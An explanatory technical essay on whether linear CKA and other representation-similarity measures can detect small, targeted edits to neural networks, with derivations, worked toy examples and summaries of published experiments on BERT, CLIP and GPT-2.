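# Can linear CKA and other similarity measures detect small, targeted changes in a neural network?

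## Representations, linear CKA and targeted edits

Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same set of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* as a way to find matching layers in separately trained networks. According to *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), researchers soon used it to draw conclusions about wide versus deep networks, transfer learning, and which layers are responsible when a network forgets an old task.

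People who modify trained models also use linear CKA. They run the same inputs through the original and modified models, compute linear CKA layer by layer, and take a score near 1 to mean that the modification left the model's representations mostly unchanged. That inference is valid only if a small change aimed at one behaviour can lower the score.

### From activations to a score

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one per neuron. The activations for $n$ inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this matrix as the layer's representation. The matrix depends on the inputs as well as the model. If an edit only affects prompts about chemistry and the inputs are all film reviews, the matrices from before and after the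 edit may be identical. For language models, researchers also have to choose which tokens' activations to use. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses the activations of the token that feeds the final classifier and, separately, the average over all tokens.

Comparing models' internal representations as well as their outputs is useful mainly because output tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to run, and two models can agree on easy inputs but differ on unusual ones. According to the 2023 survey, if two models give different outputs on an input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference is in the final classification step. Models with matching outputs can still have quite different representations. An edit that changes behaviour will therefore normally change the activations somewhere, but a single summary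 number may not reflect that change.

To compute linear CKA, take the two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same inputs and center them: subtract from each column its mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. Then form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product between the activations for input $i$ and those for input $j$, so $K$ is a table of how every input relates to every other according to one model. Linear CKA is

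$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The left-hand form is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional. The right-hand form works with neurons instead of inputs. Up to a constant, $Y^\top X$ holds the covariance between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. The two forms always agree, because $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle$ and $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ are the same sum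 in a different order.

The numerator is a rescaled version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), an older statistic designed to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its usual estimate is $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)/(n-1)^2$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the centering matrix. This estimate is too high when there are few inputs and many neurons, but a debiased version exists. HSIC grows when the activations grow, and dividing by the two norms removes that dependence. Other kernels can replace the inner product, but Kornblith and colleagues found little difference in most of their experiments, and nearly everyone uses the linear version.

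A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a layer with two neurons and four inputs, and suppose an edit changes the activations like this:

| Input | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| b | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| c | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| d | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

The two neurons average 3 and 2 in both models. Subtracting those means gives the original model the rows (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The edited model has the same first two rows, but its last two are both (0, 0).

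In the original Gram matrix, inputs a and b have inner products 4 with themselves and −4 with each other, c and d have 1 and −1, and every other entry is zero. The edited Gram matrix keeps the 4s and −4s and has zeros everywhere else. Multiplying matching entries gives $4 \times 16 = 64$. The norms are $\sqrt{4\times 16 + 4\times 1}=\sqrt{68}\approx 8.25$ and $\sqrt{64}=8$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{64}{8.25\times 8}\approx 0.970.$$

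The neuron form gives the same answer. $Y^\top X$ has a single non-zero entry, 8, whose square is 64, and $X^\top X$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, which again gives $\sqrt{68}$. Without centering, the score on these data would be 0.990, because the offset that all four inputs share would make the tables look more alike.

The original layer distinguished c from d, but the edited layer gives them identical activations, so any later layer that receives only this layer's output has to treat them as the same input. These two are half of the inputs, yet the edit lowered the score only from 1 to 0.97.

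### What moves the score and what does not

Rotating or reflecting either model's activations does not change linear CKA. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, $\mathrm{CKA}(XQ,Y)=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$, because the Gram matrix $XQ(XQ)^\top$ equals $XX^\top$. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all activations by the same positive factor also has no effect, and neither does adding the same vector to every row, since centering removes that vector.

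A similarity measure for separately trained networks almost has to have these invariances, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. A plain network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units has $(n!)^L$ orderings of its neurons that all compute the same function (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*), so a score that depended on the ordering would be useless.

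An edited model is different because it starts from the original's weights, and Song and Zheng note that fine-tuning tends to keep each hidden unit in the role it had before. The neurons already correspond, so a rotation relative to the original may be a real change. In the toy layer, an edit could swap c and d, so that c now has activations (3, 1) and d has (3, 3). If the later layers are unchanged, the model now gives d's old output for c and c's old output for d. After centering, the edit has only flipped the sign of the second neuron, which is a reflection, so linear CKA is exactly 1. Linear CKA can therefore give a perfect score even when the edited model's answers are wrong. This example doesn't show how often that happens, since an edit is unlikely to amount to an exact reflection over thousands of inputs.

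Linear CKA can change under an invertible linear map, such as one that stretches one neuron and not the other. Multiplying the second neuron of the original toy layer by 4 lowers the score against the unstretched version to 128/272, about 0.47. The next layer could cancel this stretch by dividing the matching weights by 4. In this example, then, a change that need not affect any output lowers the score by 0.53, while a change that destroys information lowers it by only 0.03. The numbers were chosen to produce this contrast, but the definition of linear CKA allows such cases because directions with large variance carry more weight in the formula.

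### Why it displaced the older measures

Before 2019, the popular measures were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each representation such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the average correlation is the similarity score. Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first drops low-variance directions, usually keeping 99% of the variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

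Plain CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map. A decent argument for this invariance is that the next layer can undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues replied first with a short theorem. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, any score with this invariance gives the same value for every full-rank representation, so it can't distinguish between them. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has examples. Their second reply was that gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different starting points end up with similar high-variance directions, so a similarity score should arguably keep information about the scale of each direction.

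They backed this up with a sanity check. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from different random initial weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. They ran the same check on ten Transformer encoders (the architecture behind current language models) that they had trained to translate English into German, reading the activations at four points within each of 12 sublayers. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer.

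| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, lowest to highest of four read-out points |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

Linear CKA's reputation rests on the results for convolutional networks, where it wins by a wide margin. The Transformer results, reported in an appendix, are much less favorable to it. Every measure does far better than chance, and CCA with squared correlations beats linear CKA at three of the four read-out points. Most of the models that people now merge or edit are Transformers, so linear CKA's 99.3% on convolutional networks is weaker support than it looks.

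Later benchmarking fits this pattern. The ReSi benchmark compared 24 measures on six tests and found that none was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on vision models and eleventh on graph networks. In one test, similarity should fall as two layers get further apart. On ResNet18, a convolutional network, the correlation between score and layer distance was 0.87 for CKA and 0.11 for PWCCA. On the language model BERT, it was 0.96 for CKA and 1.00 for PWCCA.

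A bigger limitation is that these tests don't cover small edits to a model. Picking out layer 4 from among layers 3 to 6 of a separately trained network tests for coarse differences. It only requires the right layer to score highest, so it doesn't show what a drop from 1.00 to 0.98 means. The six ReSi tests vary the training seed, the labels, the shortcut features in the data, the amount of augmentation or the layer, and none compares a model with a lightly edited copy of itself.

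### What makes an edit targeted

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses "editing" for any intervention on a model after its initial training. A targeted edit is a narrower kind, meant to alter only a few behaviours, inputs or directions. In terms of activations, "targeted" can mean three separate things. Let $E = Y - X$ be the change in a layer's representation before centering. The subtraction makes sense because the neurons in $X$ and $Y$ correspond.

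- Few inputs: only a few rows of $E$ differ from zero.
- Few directions: the rows of $E$ all lie along one or a few directions in activation space, so $E$ has low rank.
- Small size: $\lVert E\rVert_F$ is small next to the norm of the centered original.

None of these implies another. Giving a model a new answer about one person may move the activations for that person's name a long way and leave everything else in place. Removing one direction from a layer changes the activations for every input that has a component along it. Brief further training at a low learning rate can shift the activations for all inputs slightly in all directions. The toy edit that merged c and d changed two of the four inputs along one of the two directions. It removed a fifth of the total variance, which is not small, but the score was still 0.97.

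Researchers usually define success by behaviour instead. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, reports how far accuracy on a target task falls while the model retains at least 95% of its performance on a control task. This criterion is sensible, but a model can meet it whether the internal change is local or spread throughout the network.

The interventions that come up most often differ a good deal in how targeted they are.

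Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. According to Song and Zheng, it typically changes the weights relatively little. People usually fine-tune to change a model's behaviour, and even a small change in weights can alter it substantially.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one model without further training. The simplest method is to average them: $\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \theta^{(i)}$, where $\theta^{(i)}$ denotes all the weights of model $i$ and $n$ is now the number of models. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) credits an early version, "model soups", with improving accuracy and robustness by averaging models fine-tuned with different settings. Averaging tends to work when the models share a starting point. If the models were trained separately, averaging mixes unrelated neurons,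 and the result usually performs terribly.

Many merging methods rely on task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the model it started from, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Adding several of them to the starting model gives a merged model, which *M-Loss* (2026) writes as $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{n}\tau_i$, with $\lambda$ an adjustable strength. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the average of the fine-tuned models' weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors for image classification kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Whether a merge counts as a targeted edit of any one parent is an open question in each case. With two parents, the average moves each halfway to the other.

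Factual edits are intended to be among the most targeted changes to a model. They change what it outputs about a particular fact, such as who holds an office, without retraining the whole model. The new answer should hold up when the question is reworded, and answers about unrelated facts should stay the same.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some data or knowledge. People use it to comply with privacy rules or to remove dangerous or unwanted capabilities. One crude method is to train the model to do worse on the unwanted material (gradient ascent). Another is to subtract a task vector instead of adding it.

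### When the score ought to move

The subtraction experiments by Ilharco and colleagues illustrate the kind of targeted change a similarity measure would have to detect. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent reduced toxic outputs to zero but raised perplexity above $10^{10}$, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text. A random vector of the same magnitude changed neither the original model's toxicity nor its perplexity.

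The comparison is even closer in their image models. One version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, started at 64.8% average accuracy on eight target tasks and 75.5% on ImageNet, the control task. Subtracting task vectors lowered its accuracy to 19.0% on the targets and 72.9% on ImageNet. Random vectors, matched layer by layer to the magnitude of the task vectors, gave the same ImageNet accuracy but left target accuracy at 60.9%, about 42 points higher than the task vectors did.

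It would be hard to tell those two edited models apart using a similarity score that mostly tracks the size of a change, and it might also be hard using one computed only on ImageNet pictures. The wrecked GPT-2 should be easy to detect by comparison, and hardly anyone needs CKA for that. We therefore need evidence on whether linear CKA and other similarity measures change when an edit matters and stay the same when it does not. A score of 0.99 between an original and an edited model is reassuring only if a harmful edit of the same kind would have scored noticeably lower on the same inputs.

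## What the formula implies for a small edit

Much of the answer follows from the definition of linear CKA, without running a model. For idealised edits, simple algebra gives the score, which is too high for many small or local changes and far too low for some harmless ones.

### Scores bunch up near 1

Let $K$ be the centered Gram matrix of the original model and $L$ that of the edited one. Split $L$ into a multiple of $K$ and a remainder that is orthogonal to $K$, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero: $L = aK + R$. The factor $a$ has no effect on the score, since linear CKA ignores overall scale. What counts is the relative size of the remainder, $r = \lVert R\rVert_F/(a\lVert K\rVert_F)$. Substituting into the definition gives

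$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{a\lVert K\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F\sqrt{a^2\lVert K\rVert_F^2+\lVert R\rVert_F^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\approx 1-\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

Only the last step is an approximation, and it holds for small $r$.

| Relative size of the new part, $r$ | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| 0.05 | 0.9988 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 0.970 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.707 |

The four-input toy layer corresponds to the 0.25 row because the entries that the edit erased had norm 2 and the entries it kept had norm 8. CKA is symmetric, so either table can serve as the base. A new part a tenth the size of the old table lowers CKA by only 0.005, and halving an edit's effect on the table divides the drop in CKA by four.

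Any cosine has this property. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) write the loss for representational similarity analysis as half the squared distance between the two tables after scaling each to norm 1. Representational similarity analysis is a related method from neuroscience that also compares tables of pairwise similarities, and the algebra is the same for CKA.

So far $r$ refers to the Gram matrix, whereas an edit acts on activations. If $E$ is the change in the activations, with both $X$ and $E$ centered, then

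$$L-K = XE^\top+EX^\top+EE^\top.$$

The first two terms grow in proportion to the edit. They vanish if the edit pushes activations into directions the layer did not use before, because every row of $E$ is then orthogonal to every row of $X$. Only $EE^\top$ remains, and it grows with the square of the edit, so the loss in CKA grows with at most the fourth power. Halving a small edit of this kind divides the loss by about 16. Writing a small amount of information into an unused direction is therefore one of the hardest changes to detect with linear CKA.

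One response is to report the angle instead of its cosine. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) extends CKA this way to obtain a proper distance. For $r = 0.1$ the angle is 5.7 degrees, and near zero it grows in proportion to $r$, so the values for small edits are spread out and easier to read. The angle adds no information, though, because the arccosine keeps edits in the same order and gives two edits with the same CKA the same angle.

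### Directions count by the square of their variance

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th component and $u_i$ the unit vector of the inputs' scores on it, with primes for the second model. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}.$$

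Each pair of components contributes its overlap, weighted by the product of the two variances. When a component is the same in both models, that weight is its variance squared.

Suppose an edit deletes some principal components and leaves the others exactly as they were. The overlaps are 1 for each kept component with itself and 0 otherwise, so the numerator is the sum of $\lambda_i^2$ over the kept components. One factor in the denominator has the same sum under its square root, and the other has the sum over all components. Dividing leaves

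$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

If a layer has three components with variances 100, 10 and 1, the squares of the variances sum to 10,101. Deleting the last component gives a linear CKA of $\sqrt{10100/10101}$, or 0.99995, between the original and edited layers. Deleting the last two gives $\sqrt{10000/10101}$, or 0.995, although this removes about a tenth of the variance.

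An edit might instead overwrite a component with something unrelated. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out the case where random noise of equal variance replaces one component. Both norms in the denominator stay the same, so CKA equals the same ratio without the square root. For small losses, this makes the drop in CKA about twice as large.

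| Component affected | Share of variance | CKA if deleted | CKA if replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.9% | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Second | 9.0% | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Second and third | 9.9% | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| First | 90.1% | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Cloos and colleagues tested the squared dependence using neural recordings from five experiments with monkeys. They replaced one component at a time, and the measured scores matched the prediction well. They also derived that Normalized Bures Similarity, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, falls in proportion to the variance rather than its square.

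An edit can remove much more than a tenth of the variance and still score 0.995. For example, a layer might have one component of variance 100 and a thousand components of variance 0.316 each. The small components hold 76% of the total variance, but their squared variances sum to only about 100, against 10,000 for the large one. Deleting all thousand therefore leaves a CKA of 0.995. Real layers may not look like this, but the example shows that a score of 0.995 can't be read as "99.5% preserved".

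The participation ratio, $\mathrm{PR} = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, estimates how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. A component with a share $s$ of the variance has a share $s^2\,\mathrm{PR}$ of the squared variance. In a layer with a participation ratio of 25, a direction that holds 1% of the variance therefore has a share of $0.0001\times 25 = 0.0025$. Deleting it lowers CKA by about half that amount, to about 0.9987. The formula uses only the direction's variance across the evaluation inputs, so the result is the same however much the model's output depends on that direction.

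### A few changed inputs get diluted

Now suppose an edit changes the activations for a fraction $f$ of the inputs and leaves the rest alone. A Gram entry $K_{ij}$ stays the same if neither input $i$ nor input $j$ is among the affected ones, which is true of $(1-f)^2$ of the entries. Three assumptions turn that count into a score:

- The squared entries are spread evenly over the table, so the unchanged ones hold $(1-f)^2$ of the squared norm.
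- The new entries are as large overall as those they replace.
- The new entries are unrelated to the old ones, so their products average out to zero.

The numerator is then $(1-f)^2\lVert K\rVert_F^2$, the denominator is $\lVert K\rVert_F^2$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx(1-f)^2.$$

With 1% of inputs affected, the score is about 0.98. With 0.1% affected, it is 0.998.

An edit would meet these assumptions if it gave each affected prompt the activations of a random, unrelated prompt. The layer would then be useless for those prompts, so CKA would be 0.98 when the layer fails completely on 1% of the inputs. Other drastic changes to the same prompts' activations give similar scores. If the affected activations all collapse to the average, the affected rows and columns become zero and CKA is $1-f$, or 0.99. If each one flips to its exact opposite, CKA is $(1-2f)^2$, or 0.96.

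The assumption that the norm is spread evenly matters most. The score falls further if the affected inputs have unusually large activations, because their rows hold more of the norm, and less if their activations are small. The diagonal entries are always larger than typical entries, but when activation norms are similar, their share of the squared norm is only about $\mathrm{PR}/n$, which is negligible for a large evaluation set. The calculation also leaves out the small shift in the column means.

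An edit that changes a single fact, for example, can be narrow in both respects. Suppose it scrambles only the second of the three components above, and only for 1% of the inputs. The two effects multiply, so the loss is about $2f$ times that component's share of the squared variance, or $0.02\times 0.0099\approx 0.0002$. Linear CKA is then 0.9998, which most papers would print as 1.00, even though everything the layer encoded along its second most important direction is wrong for the affected inputs.

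### Harmless changes that wreck the score

The reverse error is also possible, and Davari and colleagues gave it a precise form. Take a centered representation $X$ and leave a subset $S$ of the inputs, a fraction $\rho$ of the total, where it is. Move the activations of all the other inputs by the same distance $c$ in the same direction $v$. Their Theorem 1 gives the limit of linear CKA between the original and the altered version as $c$ grows:

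$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \operatorname{mean}_{S}(x)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}_{X}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

When $c$ is very large, the altered Gram matrix contains almost no information except which inputs moved and which stayed, so the limit measures how strongly the original table already reflected that split.

The first factor, $\rho/(1-\rho)$, depends only on the sizes of the groups. It is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when few inputs are unmoved. The second factor is the squared norm of the unmoved group's mean relative to the average squared norm of all activations. Centering puts the overall mean at zero, so this factor is large only if the unmoved group was already well separated from the other inputs. The third factor is the square root of the participation ratio. For a given total variance, a layer that uses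 more dimensions has a Gram matrix with a smaller norm, so the same separation between groups accounts for a larger share of that norm. The formula does not include the direction $v$.

Davari and colleagues prove the theorem for $\rho\le 1/2$ and extend it to larger fractions in Corollary 2. They expect the second and third factors together to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That argument is weak, because shrinking all activations equally shrinks the second factor's numerator and denominator in the same proportion and leaves the factor unchanged. In the most striking case, though, the first factor alone is enough to make the limit tiny.

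Corollary 3 covers that case, a single outlier. Moving every input but one is the same, after centering, as moving that one input the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is $1/9999$. The second factor is 1 if the outlier's original activation had average norm, and the third is 5 if the participation ratio is 25. The limit is then about 0.0005, so two representations that agree exactly on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs can have a CKA near zero.

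The theorem gives only the limit, but the cosine formula also gives CKA at finite distances. If the outlier moves in a direction that the layer otherwise hardly uses, it adds a part of norm $c^2$ to the Gram matrix. The Gram matrix has a norm of $n/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ times the average squared activation norm, or 2,000 times in this example. At ten times the typical activation norm, $r$ is $100/2000 = 0.05$ and CKA is still 0.9988. At about 45 times, $r$ reaches 1 and CKA is 0.71. With only 100 inputs, $r$ reaches 1 at about 4.5 times the typical norm. Davari and colleagues likewise found that a single point had to move relatively far to produce a low score.

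A larger group doesn't have to move as far, and moving it can be just as harmless. The paper's Corollary 4 covers two groups of inputs that a flat boundary separates. Sliding one group parallel to the boundary preserves the boundary and the margins, so the same linear classifier works as before, but the theorem still applies. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the separation between them accounts for 4% of the variance, and the participation ratio is again 25. The limit is then $1\times 0.04\times 5 = 0.2$.

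Davari and colleagues point out that such a shift has no effect on the next layer's output if that layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$. This is right for a layer that takes the activations directly as input. Most Transformers, however, first rescale each activation vector, so an enormous shift in one direction would shrink the vector's other components before they reach the next layer. In those models, a score that collapses because of an extreme outlier may reflect a real change in what the network computes.

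Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) starts from two representations that are identical up to a rotation and adds strong random noise to one of them in many extra dimensions. With $k$ original dimensions and $P$ inputs, CKA drops to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, even if no later layer uses the noisy dimensions. For 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.05.

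Copying neurons can also lower the score without changing any output. Yamins and Nayebi show this for representational similarity analysis by replacing one neuron with $M$ identical copies and dividing its outgoing weight equally among them. The next layer receives the same input, but the copied neuron dominates the table. In a layer with two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, replacing the first with nine copies lowers linear CKA to 0.78.

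Besides causing false alarms when their representations change, outliers can hide an edit if both models share them. Suppose one extreme input contributes ten times as much to the norm of both Gram matrices as all other inputs together, and an edit changes only the other inputs. The relative size $r$ of the change is then about ten times smaller than it would be without the outlier, so an edit that would have scored 0.90 scores 0.999.

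### Ignoring rotations throws information away

Linear CKA ignores rotations because separately trained networks share no axes on which to compare them. Kornblith and colleagues add that if rotation doesn't change the distribution of the initial weights, training a network with rotated activations produces the same distribution of outcomes as training it without the rotation.

Neither point applies to an edited copy, because its unedited layers still use the old coordinates. Suppose an edit rotates every activation vector in a layer by 10 degrees. Each vector moves by 17% of its length, so the unchanged next layer receives different inputs, but linear CKA between the original and rotated activations is still exactly 1.

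A large class of small edits leaves the Gram matrix unchanged to first order. Suppose the change in activations is a linear function of the activations themselves, $E = XM$ for some small matrix $M$. The part of the Gram change that is proportional to the edit is then $X(M+M^\top)X^\top$, which is zero when $M^\top=-M$, as in an infinitesimal rotation. In a layer with $p$ neurons, the matrices that satisfy this condition form a space of dimension $p(p-1)/2$, just under half of the $p^2$ dimensions available to $M$.

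Anyone with both models can recover this information by computing $\lVert Y-X\rVert_F/\lVert X\rVert_F$ directly. This ratio is nonzero after a rotation and requires no alignment, but a harmless edit can produce as large a value as a harmful one. Procrustes distance would not help, because it is also invariant to rotations and reflections (*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, 2023).

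### What a high score does guarantee

Yamins and Nayebi show that a high linear CKA implies high similarity under Procrustes alignment with rescaling allowed, and under ridge regression, which predicts one representation from the other using a linear map with a penalty on large weights. This is guaranteed only for the inputs in the sample.

A bound with explicit constants gives an idea of how strong such a guarantee can be. Scale both Gram matrices to norm 1. If CKA is $1-\varepsilon$, the squared distance between them is $2\varepsilon$. The Powers–Størmer inequality, a standard result about matrices of this type, then limits what is left over after the best rotation of $Y$ onto $X$. For a layer with $p$ neurons, the leftover is at most

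$$2\sqrt{\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

as a share of the total variance of $X$. Unregularised regression does at least as well, since it may use any linear map, including that rotation.

With 1,000 neurons and a participation ratio of 25, a CKA of 0.995 guarantees only that the leftover is below 89%. Guaranteeing a leftover below 10% requires a CKA of about 0.99994. The bound is a worst case, but not an unrealistic one. In the earlier example, deleting the thousand small components removed 76% of the variance and still gave a CKA of 0.995.

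Cloos and colleagues searched for synthetic data that would reach chosen values of two similarity scores when compared with one set of monkey recordings. A high angular Procrustes score required a high CKA, but CKA could be high when the Procrustes score was not. This finding can be consistent with the guarantee from CKA to Procrustes, because that guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows and is informative only when CKA is extremely close to 1.

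A good linear regression fit between two representations does not guarantee a high CKA score. According to Yamins and Nayebi, two representations can be exact linear transformations of each other while their CKA approaches zero. A low CKA score therefore does not prove that an edit destroyed information.

### When insensitivity is what you want

Some researchers consider this stability an advantage. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) argues that a good similarity index should react barely to the loss of low-variance components and strongly to the loss of high-variance ones. In the paper's test, CKA was too insensitive even to the loss of high-variance components, but the principle is reasonable if low-variance components are mostly noise.

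*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful case for a measure that ignores some differences between networks. The paper describes an unlearning method for image models. Ideally, the method produces a model that matches one retrained from scratch without the unwanted class. Retraining starts from new random weights, so even a perfect result would differ from the retrained model in the rotation and overall scale of its activations, and in slight stretching of individual neurons. A measure that reacted to these differences would penalise perfect unlearning.

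Le and colleagues prove that linear CKA tolerates mild stretching. If each neuron is multiplied by its own positive factor, and the largest factor is less than $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest, their Lemma 2.4 bounds the loss in CKA by a constant times $\varepsilon$. The proof treats the stretched Gram matrix as the original plus a perturbation of relative size proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because CKA is a cosine, and a cosine is flat near 1, the loss is actually at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is a stronger guarantee than the lemma's. If the factors differ by up to 10%, CKA stays at or above about 0.995.

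This is a good argument for comparisons with a retrained model. It doesn't apply to comparisons between an edited model and its original, because no retraining has added random variation. In that case, a systematic 10% change in some neurons comes from the edit, and by the lemma it will barely change linear CKA, whether or not it affects behaviour.

The algebra doesn't show which of these cases real edits resemble. Davari and colleagues concede that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications, but they also cite work that traced a prominent pattern in the CKA maps of large networks to a few dominant data points. Predicting the score for a particular edit requires knowing how much variance lies along the directions it changes, how many evaluation inputs it affects and whether it moves any of them very far. These quantities could all differ between a merge, a round of fine-tuning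 and a single factual edit, so they have to be measured on actual models.

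## Experiments that change a representation by a known amount

The algebra doesn't show how real networks behave when a change has a known effect. Testing this requires both the similarity score and an independent check of what the network or its activations can still do. A useful score falls when the check shows damage and stays high when it doesn't. Three teams published such experiments in 2021 and 2022, and all found serious faults in linear CKA. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support some of their findings, but CKA performs better in these tests, relative to other measures, than it did in the earlier work.

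### Deleting components until the score reacts

In 2021, researchers mostly chose a similarity measure by arguing about which invariances it should have, and the popular measures disagreed on basic questions, such as which layers of two networks match. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging measures by their sensitivity and specificity, as statisticians judge tests. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

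For the sensitivity test they used BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They deleted principal components from one layer's activations, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured how accurately a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes only those activations as input, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On the intact last layer the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

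A deletion counted as detectable when it produced a distance larger than the average distance between the same layer in networks trained from different random seeds. The table gives the points at which deletions from the last layer crossed this threshold. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible.

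| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 350 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time linear CKA crossed the threshold, the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points above chance. This fits linear CKA's formula, which weights each component by the square of its variance.

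PWCCA reacted earliest, but it failed the specificity test. For two BERT models that differed only in their random seed, it measured a greater distance between their layer 7s than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Linear CKA could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers four or five apart. This specificity is necessary for comparing separately trained networks, but it matters much less for comparing a network with an edited copy, because the two share a seed.

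The threshold in this experiment is too lenient for edited models, because two training runs differ a good deal by chance, whereas an unedited copy scores exactly 1 against its original. By the deletion formula, each further component removed lowers linear CKA against the intact layer, so the score ranks the damaged versions correctly. But Ding and colleagues found that heavy damage can lower linear CKA by less than a change of seed does. Someone who compares an edited model only with its own original could in principle notice far smaller losses, but they would need to know how far a harmless edit lowers the score, and they might have to read it to the fourth decimal place.

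### Is deletion too artificial?

Removing 700 directions in order of size doesn't resemble how people edit models. Fine-tuning and merging are more likely to shift many directions slightly, including large ones. The probe also reads the truncated activations directly and can find information that the model itself never uses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the removal would affect the model's own later layers.

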